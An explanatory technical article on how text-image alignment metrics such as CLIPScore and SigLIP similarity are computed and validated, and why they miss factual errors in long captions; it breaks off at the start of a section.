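# CLIPScore, SigLIP similarity and TIFA: how text-image alignment metrics work, and why similarity scores miss factual errors in long captions

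## What it means for a text to match an image, and how a metric is tested

A text-image alignment metric takes an image and a text and returns a number for how well they match. Researchers use these metrics to evaluate captioning and image generation. In captioning, a model describes an existing image, and the metric scores the description. In image generation, a model draws a picture from a written prompt, and the metric scores the picture. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests image generators on 4,000 prompts, half Chinese and half English, and scores, among other things, whether each picture matches its prompt.

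One metric can often do both jobs, since each takes an image and a text as input, but different faults matter in each. A generated image may include many things that aren't in the prompt, as long as it shows everything that is. A caption can fail either by asserting something the image contradicts or by leaving out something important.

Older caption metrics count the words and phrases that a new caption shares with reference captions, which people wrote for the same image. These reference-based metrics never use the image itself, and they work badly on long captions. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, had the model LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs from COCO, a standard collection with human captions of about ten words. They asked once for a brief description and once with the model's default prompt. CIDEr, a popular reference-based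 metric, fell from 69.6 for captions averaging 14.5 words to 0.3 for captions averaging 49.5 words. The long captions scored lower because they no longer resembled the ten-word references, surely not because they were two hundred times worse. Reference-free metrics score the text against the image directly. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, argued for this on the ground that people also judge captions by looking at the picture and reading the text. Some metrics, such as Pearl (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025, *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings*), work with or without references.

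### Comparing a picture with a sentence

Reference-free metrics need a way to compare images with text. One option is to use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network computes for an input, so that inputs with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. A contrastive model such as CLIP has one network for images and another for texts. Its training pulls the vectors of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used represents every image and every text as 512 numbers, however much the text contains.

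Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors u and v point the same way:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results; the bottom multiplies their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. *DEPICT* (2026) calls metrics that work this way embedding-similarity metrics. CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine, is one of them.

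The other option is a vision-language model (VLM), such as GPT-4o or Gemini, which takes an image and text as input and writes text. A model used to answer questions about images is called a visual question answering (VQA) model. A metric can compute a score from the model's answers to questions such as "Is there a checkered flag?", as TIFA does, or it can have the model judge directly whether a statement about the image is true.

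### Three things that one number can mix

In *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions*, Gordon, Bitton and colleagues (2025) had people check each sentence of captions written by vision-language models for a benchmark called DOCCI-Critique. One image shows a car in front of a mural of a red Formula 1 racing car. The caption correctly places a large mural behind the car, but it puts the number 16 on the side of the racing car, and the raters objected that the number is on the front. The caption also gives the mural a background with the blue, white and red of the French flag and a checkered flag. One rater noted that the colours are there but there is no checkered flag.

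This caption matches its image in topic, since both are about a car, a mural and motor racing. Its coverage, meaning how much of the image it mentions, is also good, down to the number on the racing car. Its factual accuracy, meaning whether what it mentions is true, is poor, because two of these three sentences contain a factual error, which papers often call a hallucination. A single alignment score has to combine topic, coverage and accuracy, and how it does so is rarely explicit.

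Coverage and accuracy can conflict. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, scored coverage (which they called recall) and accuracy (precision) separately from 1 to 5. One of their images shows an otter on the sand beside two frisbees. The caption "there is something on something" would get 5 for precision and 1 for recall, while "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" would get 3 for precision and 5 for recall. Their overall score averages the two, so the caption with the wrong animal wins by 4 to 3. This is sensible for ranking captions by usefulness, but it doesn't help find errors. When Kasai and colleagues compared CLIPScore with these ratings, it correlated at 0.28 with recall and only 0.17 with precision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. CLIPScore therefore leaned towards coverage in this test, though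 the captions were short and the captioning models are now old.

Newer work tends to report the two separately. *ReflectCAP* (2026) measures factuality by splitting a caption into single statements and checking each one. It measures coverage with prepared questions about the image, which a model must answer from the caption alone. *CapProbe* (2026) also has a language model answer multiple-choice questions from the caption, with "Uncertain" as a permitted answer, and its arithmetic makes the blending visible:

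accuracy over all questions = accuracy on the questions answered × share of questions answered

A caption that lets the model answer 90% of the questions, with 60% of those answers right, scores 0.54. So does a caption that lets it answer 60% of the questions, with 90% of those answers right. Even accuracy on the answered questions is an imperfect measure of the caption's truth, as *CapProbe* acknowledges, because the answering model itself makes mistakes and lucky guesses.

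### Kinds of factual error

*AlignBench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) collected sentences from six captioners and two image generators and sorted the errors into eight types, with the rest labelled "other". The definitions and examples below follow that paper.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | the noun | a dog described as a cat |
| Attribute | a colour, size or action | a red car described as blue |
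| Number | a count | "three people" where there are two |
| Text | the reading of visible writing | a misread shop sign |
| Relation | how things stand to each other | a man "riding" a horse he is standing beside |
| Location | where something is | a cup "on the table" that is on the floor |
| Direction | which way something faces | a person "facing left" who faces right |
| Illusion | the thing is not there at all | a flying bird in an empty sky |

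In this scheme the 16 on the side of the racing car is a location error and the checkered flag is an illusion. Attribute errors were the largest group for many captioners, and misread text was common too, probably because small lettering is hard for the models to read. Image generators, by contrast, often got directions wrong.

The number of errors also varies with position in the caption. Saito and colleagues found the fewest in the opening sentence, which usually sums up the scene, and the most in the second to fourth. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided captions from six models into quarters and compared the sentences with a human reference caption. Sentences that contradicted the reference were most common in the middle quarters, where models add fine detail. Sentences that the reference neither supported nor contradicted rose from 10% of the first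 quarter to 28% of the last, as captions turned to general remarks such as "the overall atmosphere is calm and pleasant". Some of that 28% may be correct detail that the human writer left out, since the sentences were not checked against the image.

A sentence about a calm atmosphere is hard to call true or false, and benchmarks treat such sentences differently. Gordon and colleagues let raters choose entailment (the image supports the sentence), contradiction, neutral (the image does not show whether the sentence is true) or "nothing to assess". A sentence counted as non-factual if most raters chose neutral or contradiction. Saito and colleagues used correct, incorrect and unknown, and excluded the unknown sentences from the evaluation. A remark about the wind in a still photograph could therefore count as an error in one dataset and be left out of the other. Saito and colleagues' annotators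 gave matching labels 77% of the time, but most sentences are correct, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28. The researchers settled the conflicting cases themselves.

### Testing a metric against people

To test a metric, researchers collect human judgments of images and texts and check how well the metric's scores agree with them. The right measure of agreement depends on what the people were asked to do.

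If they gave ratings, the usual choice is a rank correlation, which compares orderings and ignores the size of the scores. Kendall's τ goes through every pair of items and checks whether the metric and the raters put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, a τ of 0.5 means agreement on three pairs out of four. The variants τ-b and τ-c differ in how they treat ties. Spearman's ρ replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Both τ and ρ run from −1 to 1, and papers often multiply them by 100. On a dataset in which people graded captions from 1 to 4, Hessel and colleagues reported a τ-c of 0.51 for CLIPScore and 0.44 for CIDEr, although only CIDEr used human reference captions.

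Rank correlation can also compare metrics with each other. *JoLT* (2026), a paper on high-resolution image generation, compared nine alignment metrics on the same generated images and found an average pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.245. If the metrics all measured the same property, they should agree far more closely.

If people chose between two items, the measure is pairwise accuracy: the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the item that people preferred. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) applies it to two pictures made from one prompt. Hessel and colleagues applied it to two captions of one image. When both captions were human-written and one was wrong, CLIPScore favoured the right one in 99.3% of pairs. When both were correct and the raters merely preferred one, it agreed with them in 56.5%, not far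 above a coin toss. (The raters, oddly, saw another human caption and not the image.)

CLIPScore was also tested on FOIL, a dataset that makes a correct caption wrong by changing one noun phrase, for instance "motorcycle" to "bicycle". It scored the correct version higher in 87.2% of cases. This is some evidence that the metric is sensitive to wrong objects in short captions. But the test only required ranking two versions of the same caption, and someone checking a new caption has no correct version to compare it with.

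ROC-AUC is closer to that situation. It applies when people have labelled each item true or false, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. As *LogicVal* (2026) puts the scale, 0.5 is random and 1.0 is perfect. A small case can be done by hand. Take the two false sentences about the mural, add three true ones, and suppose that a metric gives these scores:

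| Sentence | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.9 |
| B | true | 0.7 |
| The 16 is on the side | false | 0.6 |
| C | true | 0.4 |
| There is a checkered flag | false | 0.3 |

Three true and two false sentences make six true-false pairs. A pair counts as a win if the true sentence scores higher, and as half a win if the scores tie. A and B outscore both false sentences, which gives four wins. C outscores only the flag sentence, which gives a fifth. The ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the sentence about the 16 scored 0.95 instead, it would outscore all three true sentences. That would leave three wins in six and an ROC-AUC of 0.5, even though the flag sentence would still score lowest.

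Computing ROC-AUC does not require a passing score, and an imbalanced dataset does not inflate it. About 83% of the labelled sentences in *AlignBench* are correct, so a detector that marked every sentence correct would be right 83% of the time but have an ROC-AUC of 0.5. The measure is also harder to do well on than the FOIL test, because it usually compares sentences about different images. For example, a true sentence about a cluttered street has to outscore a false one about a plain portrait. Saito and colleagues compute ROC-AUC separately for each captioner, so a detector gains nothing by recognising the style of a careful captioner.

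### Good rankings from poor detection

Developers often want to know which captioner is better, not which sentences are wrong, so they average a metric over all of each system's captions. The average can rank the captioners correctly even when the metric is wrong about many individual sentences. For example, a detector might flag 60% of false sentences and 20% of true ones. If captioner X gets 5 sentences in 100 wrong and captioner Y gets 50 wrong, the detector flags 22 of X's sentences (3 false and 19 true) and 40 of Y's (30 false and 10 true). Over several hundred sentences, the gap between 22% and 40% is large enough to rank the two correctly. Yet the detector misses 40% of the false sentences, and 19 of its 22 flags for X are false alarms.

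Real detectors can also rank captioners well but judge individual sentences less reliably. Gordon and colleagues found that Gemini-2.0-Flash ranked 14 captioners almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 depending on how correct captions were counted. On individual sentences, its ROC-AUC was 0.73. The share of correct sentences ranged from 45.6% to 97.1% across captioners, so the differences were large enough to show up in average scores.

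Rankings are less reliable when the systems are few or write in different styles. Hessel and colleagues had only 12 systems for their own system-level test and said this worried them. Averaging cancels random errors but not a bias against one system's writing style. Kasai and colleagues included human captions as a fifth "system" beside four models. Their raters scored the human captions highest, at 4.56, compared with 4.25 for the best model. The CIDEr scores were 141.8 for that model and 111.5 for the humans, while their CLIPScores were almost equal, at 0.784 and 0.791.

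## How CLIPScore and SigLIP similarity are computed

CLIPScore uses CLIP, a contrastive model that OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP to predict which caption goes with which image, using 400 million pairs from the web. Hessel and colleagues used the trained model to score captions, though OpenAI had not built it for that purpose. They kept its weights fixed and scored each caption by the cosine between the image vector and the text vector. The meaning of that cosine therefore depends on how CLIP learned its vectors.

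### Two encoders, one vector each

CLIPScore uses the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Its image encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each 32 pixels wide. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then processes the patches in twelve layers, updating the representation of each patch with information from the others. The encoder outputs one vector of 512 numbers for the whole picture. The text encoder is also a twelve-layer transformer, but it processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of about 49,000. It outputs one vector of the same length for the whole text.

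The two encoders work independently, so an image gets the same vector whatever its caption is, and vice versa. The only comparison is the cosine similarity between the two complete vectors, so no step compares a particular word with a particular part of the image. Hessel and colleagues also tried versions that matched image regions with individual tokens, but these performed no better in their tests.

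### The softmax loss for a batch of three

Training proceeds in batches. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the batch contains photos of a dog on a beach, a dog on a sofa and a bus, each with its own caption. Three image vectors and three text vectors give nine cosines:

| | Beach caption | Sofa caption | Bus caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
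| Sofa photo | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bus photo | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The matching pairs lie on the diagonal. The training loss is small when each diagonal entry is well above the other entries in its row and column. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, the paper that introduced SigLIP, write CLIP's loss in this form:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{t s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{t s_{ji}}}\right]$$

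Here N is the number of pairs, s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, and t is a positive number that scales the cosines. Many papers write 1/τ instead of t and call τ the temperature. Each fraction is a softmax. The exponentials make all the numbers positive, and the division makes them add up to 1, so the result is the probability the model assigns to the correct match. The left fraction compares an image with all the texts, and the right one compares a text with all the images. Researchers call this loss InfoNCE.

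Take t = 10. For the beach photo, the scaled cosines are 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. The probability of the right caption is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, and its negative logarithm is 0.41. The other five choices work the same way:

| Choice | Probability of the right partner | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Beach photo among captions | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Sofa photo among captions | 0.67 | 0.41 |
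| Bus photo among captions | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Beach caption among photos | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Sofa caption among photos | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Bus caption among photos | 0.79 | 0.24 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 0.33. If all nine cosines were equal, every probability would be 1/3 and the loss would be 1.10. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights of both encoders in small steps. In this batch, most of the loss comes from confusing the two dogs, since the bus is easy to tell apart from them.

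CLIP also learns t, which starts at about 14 (a temperature of 0.07) and is capped at 100 during training. At t = 100, the beach photo's scaled cosines are 30, 20 and 10, and the probability of the right caption rises to 0.99995. The loss is then almost zero, although the cosines have not changed. Matching pairs can therefore end up with cosines that look low. Once the right caption's cosine is 0.1 above those of the other captions in the batch, raising it beyond 0.30 would barely reduce the loss.

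The softmax depends only on the differences between the cosines. Adding 0.2 to all nine would multiply the top and bottom of every fraction by the same amount and leave the loss at 0.33, so training never sets a cosine value that means "this caption is correct". Training also assumes that a text from one pair does not describe the image in another, an assumption Zhai and colleagues call "noisy and imperfect". If the beach caption were just "my dog", it would fit both dog photos, but the loss would still count one of those matches as wrong.

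*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) shows that an ideally trained model's score would track a density ratio, which is how many times more often a text and an image occur together than they would by chance. "A photo" goes with almost any picture, so its ratio is close to 1. "A dog on a beach" appears far more often with pictures of dogs on beaches than with other pictures, so its ratio for those pictures is high. A high score therefore suggests that the text and image are strongly associated in the web data, which is usually the case for true captions but also for some false ones.

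### From the cosine to CLIPScore

To score a caption, Hessel and colleagues put the words "A photo depicts" in front of it, which improved the agreement with human ratings slightly. They compute the caption's vector c and the image's vector v, and then

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to make scores easier to read, so a cosine of 0.30 gives a score of 0.75. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines from roughly 0 to 0.4 and never a negative one, so the factor spreads scores over most of the range from 0 to 1, though a cosine of 0.42 would give 1.05. Multiplying by 2.5 doesn't change which of two captions scores higher. A dataset's score is the average over its image-caption pairs.

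CLIPScore multiplies the cosine by 2.5, which can make differences look bigger than they are. Kasai and colleagues found average scores of 0.784 for the best captioning model and 0.791 for human captions, which correspond to cosines of 0.314 and 0.316.

If human reference captions are available, RefCLIPScore uses them as well. It compares the candidate's vector with the vector of each reference, keeps the highest cosine, and takes the harmonic mean of this and the CLIPScore. For two numbers a and b, the harmonic mean is 2ab/(a + b). Suppose the CLIPScore is 0.75 and the candidate's cosines with three references are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Then

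RefCLIPScore = 2 × 0.75 × 0.85 / (0.75 + 0.85) ≈ 0.80

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs. With a best reference cosine of 0.25, the result would be 0.375, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. To score well, a caption therefore needs to be close to both the image and at least one reference. The factor of 2.5 matters here because two texts usually have a much higher cosine than a text and an image. Without it, the smaller image term would dominate the result.

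Papers often compute "CLIP scores" in other ways. *BideDPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, multiplies the cosine by 100 and uses a larger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) uses the name CLIPScore for the plain cosine. Papers could therefore report the same cosine of 0.30 as 0.75, 30 or 0.30. Scores from different CLIP models are not comparable even when converted to the same scale. Hessel and colleagues warned that their factor of 2.5 suits only ViT-B/32, since cosines from a larger model may be distributed differently.

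### SigLIP's sigmoid loss

Zhai and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for every combination of image and text. SigLIP has the same two-encoder design as CLIP, but for each pair it computes the probability that the two belong together:

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(t\, s_{ij} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. Training adjusts both the scale t and the bias b. The loss adds up −log p for the matching pairs and −log(1 − p) for all the mismatched ones, and divides by the number of images. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed, but its pseudocode agrees with the version here.)

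Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10, so a matching pair from the table above, with a cosine of 0.30, gets a probability of σ(3 − 10), or about 0.0009. The model therefore starts by treating nearly every pair as a mismatch. This is sensible because a batch of 16,384 pairs contains about 268 million mismatched combinations, and only one in every 16,384 combinations is a match. An untrained model, whose cosines are near zero, gives each combination a probability of σ(−10), about 1 in 22,000. Without the bias, the probabilities would start near one half, and the first training steps would mostly correct the mismatches. Zhai and colleagues found that the bias raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0% on ImageNet, a benchmark in which the model picks a label for a photo.

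After training, t might be about 100 and b about −25 (round numbers for illustration). The matching pairs in the table then get σ(5), or 0.993, and the mixed-up dogs get σ(−5), or 0.007. For every image, a cosine of 0.25 gives a probability of one half. If we again add 0.2 to all nine cosines, the softmax loss stays the same, but the sigmoid loss rises sharply because the mixed-up dogs now have cosines of 0.40 and probabilities close to 1. SigLIP's training thus ties cosines to a common threshold, while CLIP's only requires each matching pair to score higher than the mismatched pairs it is compared with. In principle this should make SigLIP scores easier to compare across images, which is necessary for flagging false captions. Zhai and colleagues did not test that. They wanted more efficient training, and they evaluated the model on labelling photos and on retrieval, which means finding the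 right caption for an image or the right image for a caption.

The sigmoid loss uses less memory because it drops the sums in the softmax's denominators, which require the similarities across the entire batch. On four of Google's TPU chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with the sigmoid loss and 2,048 with the softmax. The sigmoid also gave better models when batches were small. At a batch size of 512, Zhai (2023) reports in its supplement ImageNet accuracies of 51.5% for the sigmoid and 47.7% for the softmax. At about 32,000, both reached 69.9%.

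In another experiment, more relevant to detail, they trained with batches of about 16,000 pairs but ignored most of the mismatches. When they kept only the easiest mismatches, which the model already scored as clear mismatches, training failed. When they kept only the hardest, the model performed almost as well as with all of them. Most of the learning from mismatches therefore comes from captions that nearly fit. But a batch of web captions contains these only by chance. It will often include a caption about another dog, but almost never one that is right except for where the number sits on a racing car.

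### What a "SigLIP score" can mean

A reported SigLIP score may be the raw cosine, the sigmoid probability, or a softmax over several candidate texts. *PixelBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can draw pixel art, uses the cosine. It compares each drawing with 100 or 500 texts of the form "a pixel art icon depicting ..." and counts how often the intended text has the highest cosine. The example code in Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation applies the sigmoid and prints the result as the probability that the image matches the text. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that when SigLIP is used to classify images, users typically apply a softmax over the candidates, although the model was trained with a sigmoid loss.

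These choices can give very different numbers for one image. In *Very flat output?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Moghrua asked why SigLIP's probabilities were almost all zero. Another user posted a picture, apparently of a box of cat food, for which "a cat" got a probability of 0.000044, still the highest of the four animals tested. A softmax over "a dog", "a cat" and "a beignet" gave "a cat" 0.98. Wording also made a large difference, as "a catfood box" got 0.351 but the more detailed "a cat on a catfood box" got 0.024.

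One of SigLIP's developers replied in the thread that this was expected because the released model is not calibrated, so its probabilities may not match how often it is right. The remedy was to adjust the bias by hand until the probabilities looked reasonable for the task. In the illustration above, raising b from −25 to −22 raises the probability for a cosine of 0.22 from 0.05 to 0.5.

The sigmoid always rises with the cosine, so both rank image-text pairs in the same order and have the same ROC-AUC, whatever the bias. The softmax value for one text, however, depends on which other texts are in the list, so "a cat" can score 0.98 simply because the alternatives are worse.

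The scale of the scores matters when someone sets a passing threshold. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) converts a similarity s into σ(αs + β), which has the same form as SigLIP's own probability. The slope α corrects overconfident or underconfident scores, and β corrects an overall offset. The paper notes that two models can rank captions alike and still pass different captions at the same threshold. This calibration makes a threshold easier to choose, but it cannot reorder the captions, so a false caption with a higher similarity than a true one will also have a higher calibrated score.

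There is some disagreement over whether SigLIP similarity is a suitable metric. *Probing CLIP's Comprehension of 360-Degree Textual and Visual Semantics* (2026) rejected it for its own measurements after comparing how much a CLIP model's and a SigLIP model's scores changed when pictures were mirrored or shifted sideways, with the part that left one edge reappearing at the other. CLIP's scores changed more under the shift than under mirroring, but SigLIP's did not, and the paper concluded that SigLIP's scores do not reliably reflect how well image and text match. This is weak evidence about captions, because the test changed only the pictures, and a shifted picture still contains most of the same objects. The paper also stated in April 2026 that nobody used the SigLIP score as an alignment metric, but *PixelBench* was using it as one by November.

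### What SigLIP 2 changed

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps SigLIP's architecture and sigmoid loss and adds training tasks. The main addition is a decoder, a small text-writing network that reads the image encoder's output for each patch before the encoder pools the patches into one vector. During training, the decoder captions the image, predicts a region's position from its description, and describes a region from its position. The decoder was used only to improve the encoder, and Google did not release it.

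For the last fifth of training, Tschannen and colleagues added two tasks that use no text. In self-distillation, the encoder is given a small part of an image and learns to reproduce what a slowly updated copy of itself computes from the whole image. In masked prediction, half of the patches are hidden, and the encoder learns to reproduce the copy's features for them. The training data came from a collection of 10 billion web images and was 90% English and 10% other languages. The smallest models got an extra training stage that used a larger model to help select the most instructive examples. This should supply harder mismatches, but only ones that occur among web captions.

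The results improved most on tasks about parts of images. On RefCOCO, where a model has to find the region a phrase describes, accuracy for the large model rose from 67.3% to 86.0%. Gains on whole-image tasks were smaller. At the same model size, the right image ranked first for 54.7% of COCO captions, up from 51.2%, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.5%.

The large gain on RefCOCO is weak evidence that SigLIP 2 is a better similarity metric. For that test, Tschannen and colleagues trained a new decoder on the separate patch features, which can hold details that the pooled vector has lost. A similarity score uses only the pooled vector. Retrieval also uses the pooled vector, and it improved by a few points. Some of the finer information may well reach the score, but the paper includes no test in which a caption contains a false detail.

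### What CLIPScore was validated on

The case for CLIPScore in 2021 rested largely on short descriptions of everyday photographs. In Flickr8K-Expert, experts graded 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1, for a caption unrelated to the image, to 4, for one without errors. Composite contains about 12,000 human judgments of captions for photos from COCO and two Flickr collections. The table gives the rank correlation (τ-c, multiplied by 100) between several metrics and the human grades, as Hessel and colleagues reported it:

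| Metric | Compares the caption with | Flickr8K-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | references | 43.9 | 37.7 |
| SPICE | references | 44.9 | 40.3 |
| ViLBERTScore-F | references and image | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| CLIPScore | image | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| RefCLIPScore | references and image | 53.0 | 55.4 |

SPICE was a serious competitor because it breaks captions down into objects, attributes and relations before comparing them, so CLIPScore's win over it was surprising at the time. The exact figures depend on how the grades in Flickr8K-Expert are handled. Each caption has three, and Hessel and colleagues followed most earlier work in treating them as separate data points. Averaging the three grades first raises SPICE from 44.9 to 52.9, so one paper's figure can be higher than another's only because the two papers handled the grades differently.

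Pascal-50S, a set of 4,000 caption pairs, shows more clearly where the agreement comes from. The table gives each metric's pairwise accuracy against the majority of raters, in percent:

| The two captions | CLIPScore | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, one belonging to another image | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| One by a human, one by a machine | 96.4 | 90.5 |
| Both by machines | 70.4 | 64.8 |
| Human-written, both correct | 56.5 | 65.1 |

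CLIPScore is very good at detecting captions that belong to a different picture. CLIP is trained to make this distinction, but the task is also easy. BLEU-4, a cruder metric that counts shared word sequences, got 90.6% on the same pairs. Detecting such gross errors also helps a metric on Flickr8K-Expert, where the lowest grade is for captions unrelated to the image. The captions in these datasets are single sentences, so a strong correlation on them is weak evidence that a metric can detect one wrong colour in a paragraph. Of the original tests, only FOIL, which swaps a single noun phrase, was aimed at small errors.

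Hessel and colleagues also looked for cases where CLIPScore would fail. To rule out that CLIP had memorised web images, they tested it on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. CLIPScore picked the caption that most raters preferred in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for always picking the shorter caption. On descriptions that Twitter users and software had written for blind readers, its correlation with quality ratings was 48.4, far above the 15 of the best reference-based metric, which was at a disadvantage because its only reference was the text of the tweet. CLIPScore did worse on news captions, where it agreed with people in 65% of pairs, compared with 93% for the reference-based METEOR, because news captions are full of names and occasions that nobody could verify from the picture.

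Larger CLIP models have since improved the results with the same formula. Gomes, Zerva and Martins (2025), in *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning*, tested 19 models on the same kind of data. The original ViT-B/32 scored 51.5 on Flickr8K-Expert and 51.4 on Composite, while an Apple model about nine times as large scored 56.6 and 55.9. But even a large model often missed small errors on VALSE, a benchmark that pairs correct captions with versions altered in one respect, such as a count or a spatial relation. The large multilingual model they chose scored the correct caption higher in 67.6% of English cases, when guessing would give 50%. Further training on human ratings and multilingual captions raised this to 69.7%.

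CLIPScore's other strength is speed. In 2021, Hessel and colleagues scored about 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card, so a million pairs would take a little over four hours. The separate encoders save even more computation when many images are compared with many texts. Scoring 1,000 images against 1,000 texts takes 2,000 encoder runs, after which the million cosines require only simple multiplication and addition. A model that reads the image and text together would have to process each of the million combinations.

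CLIPScore is a single number that doesn't show which word is wrong or how certain the score is. In *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2025) tried to recover both. They mask random words of the caption and random patches of the image, recompute CLIPScore each time, and record how the score changes when a given word is missing. Suppose a caption describes a cat on the beach, but the photo shows a dog. If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.66 whenever "cat" is hidden, the word was lowering the score and is probably wrong. The method flags a word if the rise is above a threshold, which is set using labelled captions to keep the false alarm rate below a limit the user chooses. It performed about as well as more complicated methods, but two of its three test sets contain only swapped nouns. It is also slower than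 ordinary CLIPScore, since every masked version of the caption or image needs its own pass through an encoder.

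## Why one wrong detail can leave the similarity score unchanged or raise it

The same CLIP model does better than chance on one test of caption errors and worse than chance on another. On FOIL, which pairs a short true caption with a copy in which one noun phrase is wrong, CLIPScore gives the true caption the higher score 87.2% of the time. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (Kargi, Uselis and Oh, 2026) compares a short correct description with a longer one that adds a wrong detail, and CLIP gives the correct description the higher score only 34.0% of the time. Guessing would get 50% on either test.

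### Swapping a noun and adding a detail

Shekhar and colleagues built FOIL in 2017 by putting a plausible but wrong noun phrase into human captions of COCO photographs. Hessel and colleagues took one pair of true and altered captions for each of 32,000 images and counted how often each metric scored the true one higher. Choosing by length alone gets 50.2%, so caption length doesn't reveal which one was altered. CLIPScore's 87.2% is a respectable result, given that Shekhar and colleagues reported roughly 92% human agreement on a version of the task without pairs.

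The half-truth test also starts from human captions. A language model splits each caption into entities, such as "a brown horse", and relations between two entities, such as "person riding horse". It then makes a wrong version of each part by changing one thing. The starting text, which Kargi and colleagues call the anchor, is one correct entity. Adding the wrong version of another part to the anchor gives the half-truth.

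Suppose a photo shows a brown horse beside a white fence, and the anchor is "a brown horse". An entity addition could give "a brown horse and a red fence". A relation addition could give "a brown horse and a brown horse on a white fence". (The paper's formula really does name the anchor twice in the second case.)

The language model works from the caption alone, so some of its wrong versions happen to be true. Two other models screened the candidates, and Kargi and colleagues then checked them by hand against the images, discarding any that were correct or ambiguous. This step matters: when a vision-language model audited 1,000 unchecked examples from the same pipeline, it flagged about a quarter as accidentally true. The final set has 1,437 comparisons, 757 with an added entity and 680 with an added relation. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP scored the anchor above the half-truth:

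| Captions and source of the wrong details | Comparisons | All | Added entity | Added relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, details by Qwen3-8B | 509 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 27.8 |
| COCO, details by Mistral-8B | 454 | 28.6 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| CC3M (web captions), details by Qwen3-8B | 474 | 36.1 | 46.6 | 24.2 |

CLIP is below 50% in every cell, so the result doesn't depend on the errors from one language model or on one collection of photographs.

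The two tests differ because a swap removes true content and an addition does not. If the photo shows a motorcycle, changing "motorcycle" to "bicycle" replaces a word that fits the image with one that fits less well. An added phrase often contains something true as well as the error. Of the 509 comparisons in the first row, only 195 add a wrong object. In the other 314, the error is in an attribute, in the relation itself or in which thing does what to which, so every noun still names something that the human caption mentions. For example, "A brown horse and a red fence" mentions a real fence, which the anchor leaves out. If the score rises with each matching noun and hardly reacts to the incorrect "red", the half-truth scores higher than the anchor.

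CLIP may simply prefer longer texts. To check whether models distinguish correct additions from false ones, Kargi and colleagues also scored a correct addition, such as "a brown horse and a white fence". They counted how often the correct addition scored above the anchor and the anchor scored above the half-truth. CLIP produced this order in 18.9% of the 509 comparisons. It scored the anchor above the half-truth in 34.0%, so in 15.1% it did so without also scoring the correct addition above the anchor. These cases make up nearly half of CLIP's successes on the original test, and 58% for relations. Since a true detail did not raise the score in these cases either, the success may have had little to do with the added detail being false. If anything, the 34.0% therefore overstates how well CLIP detects false details.

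### Why a plausible detail can raise the score

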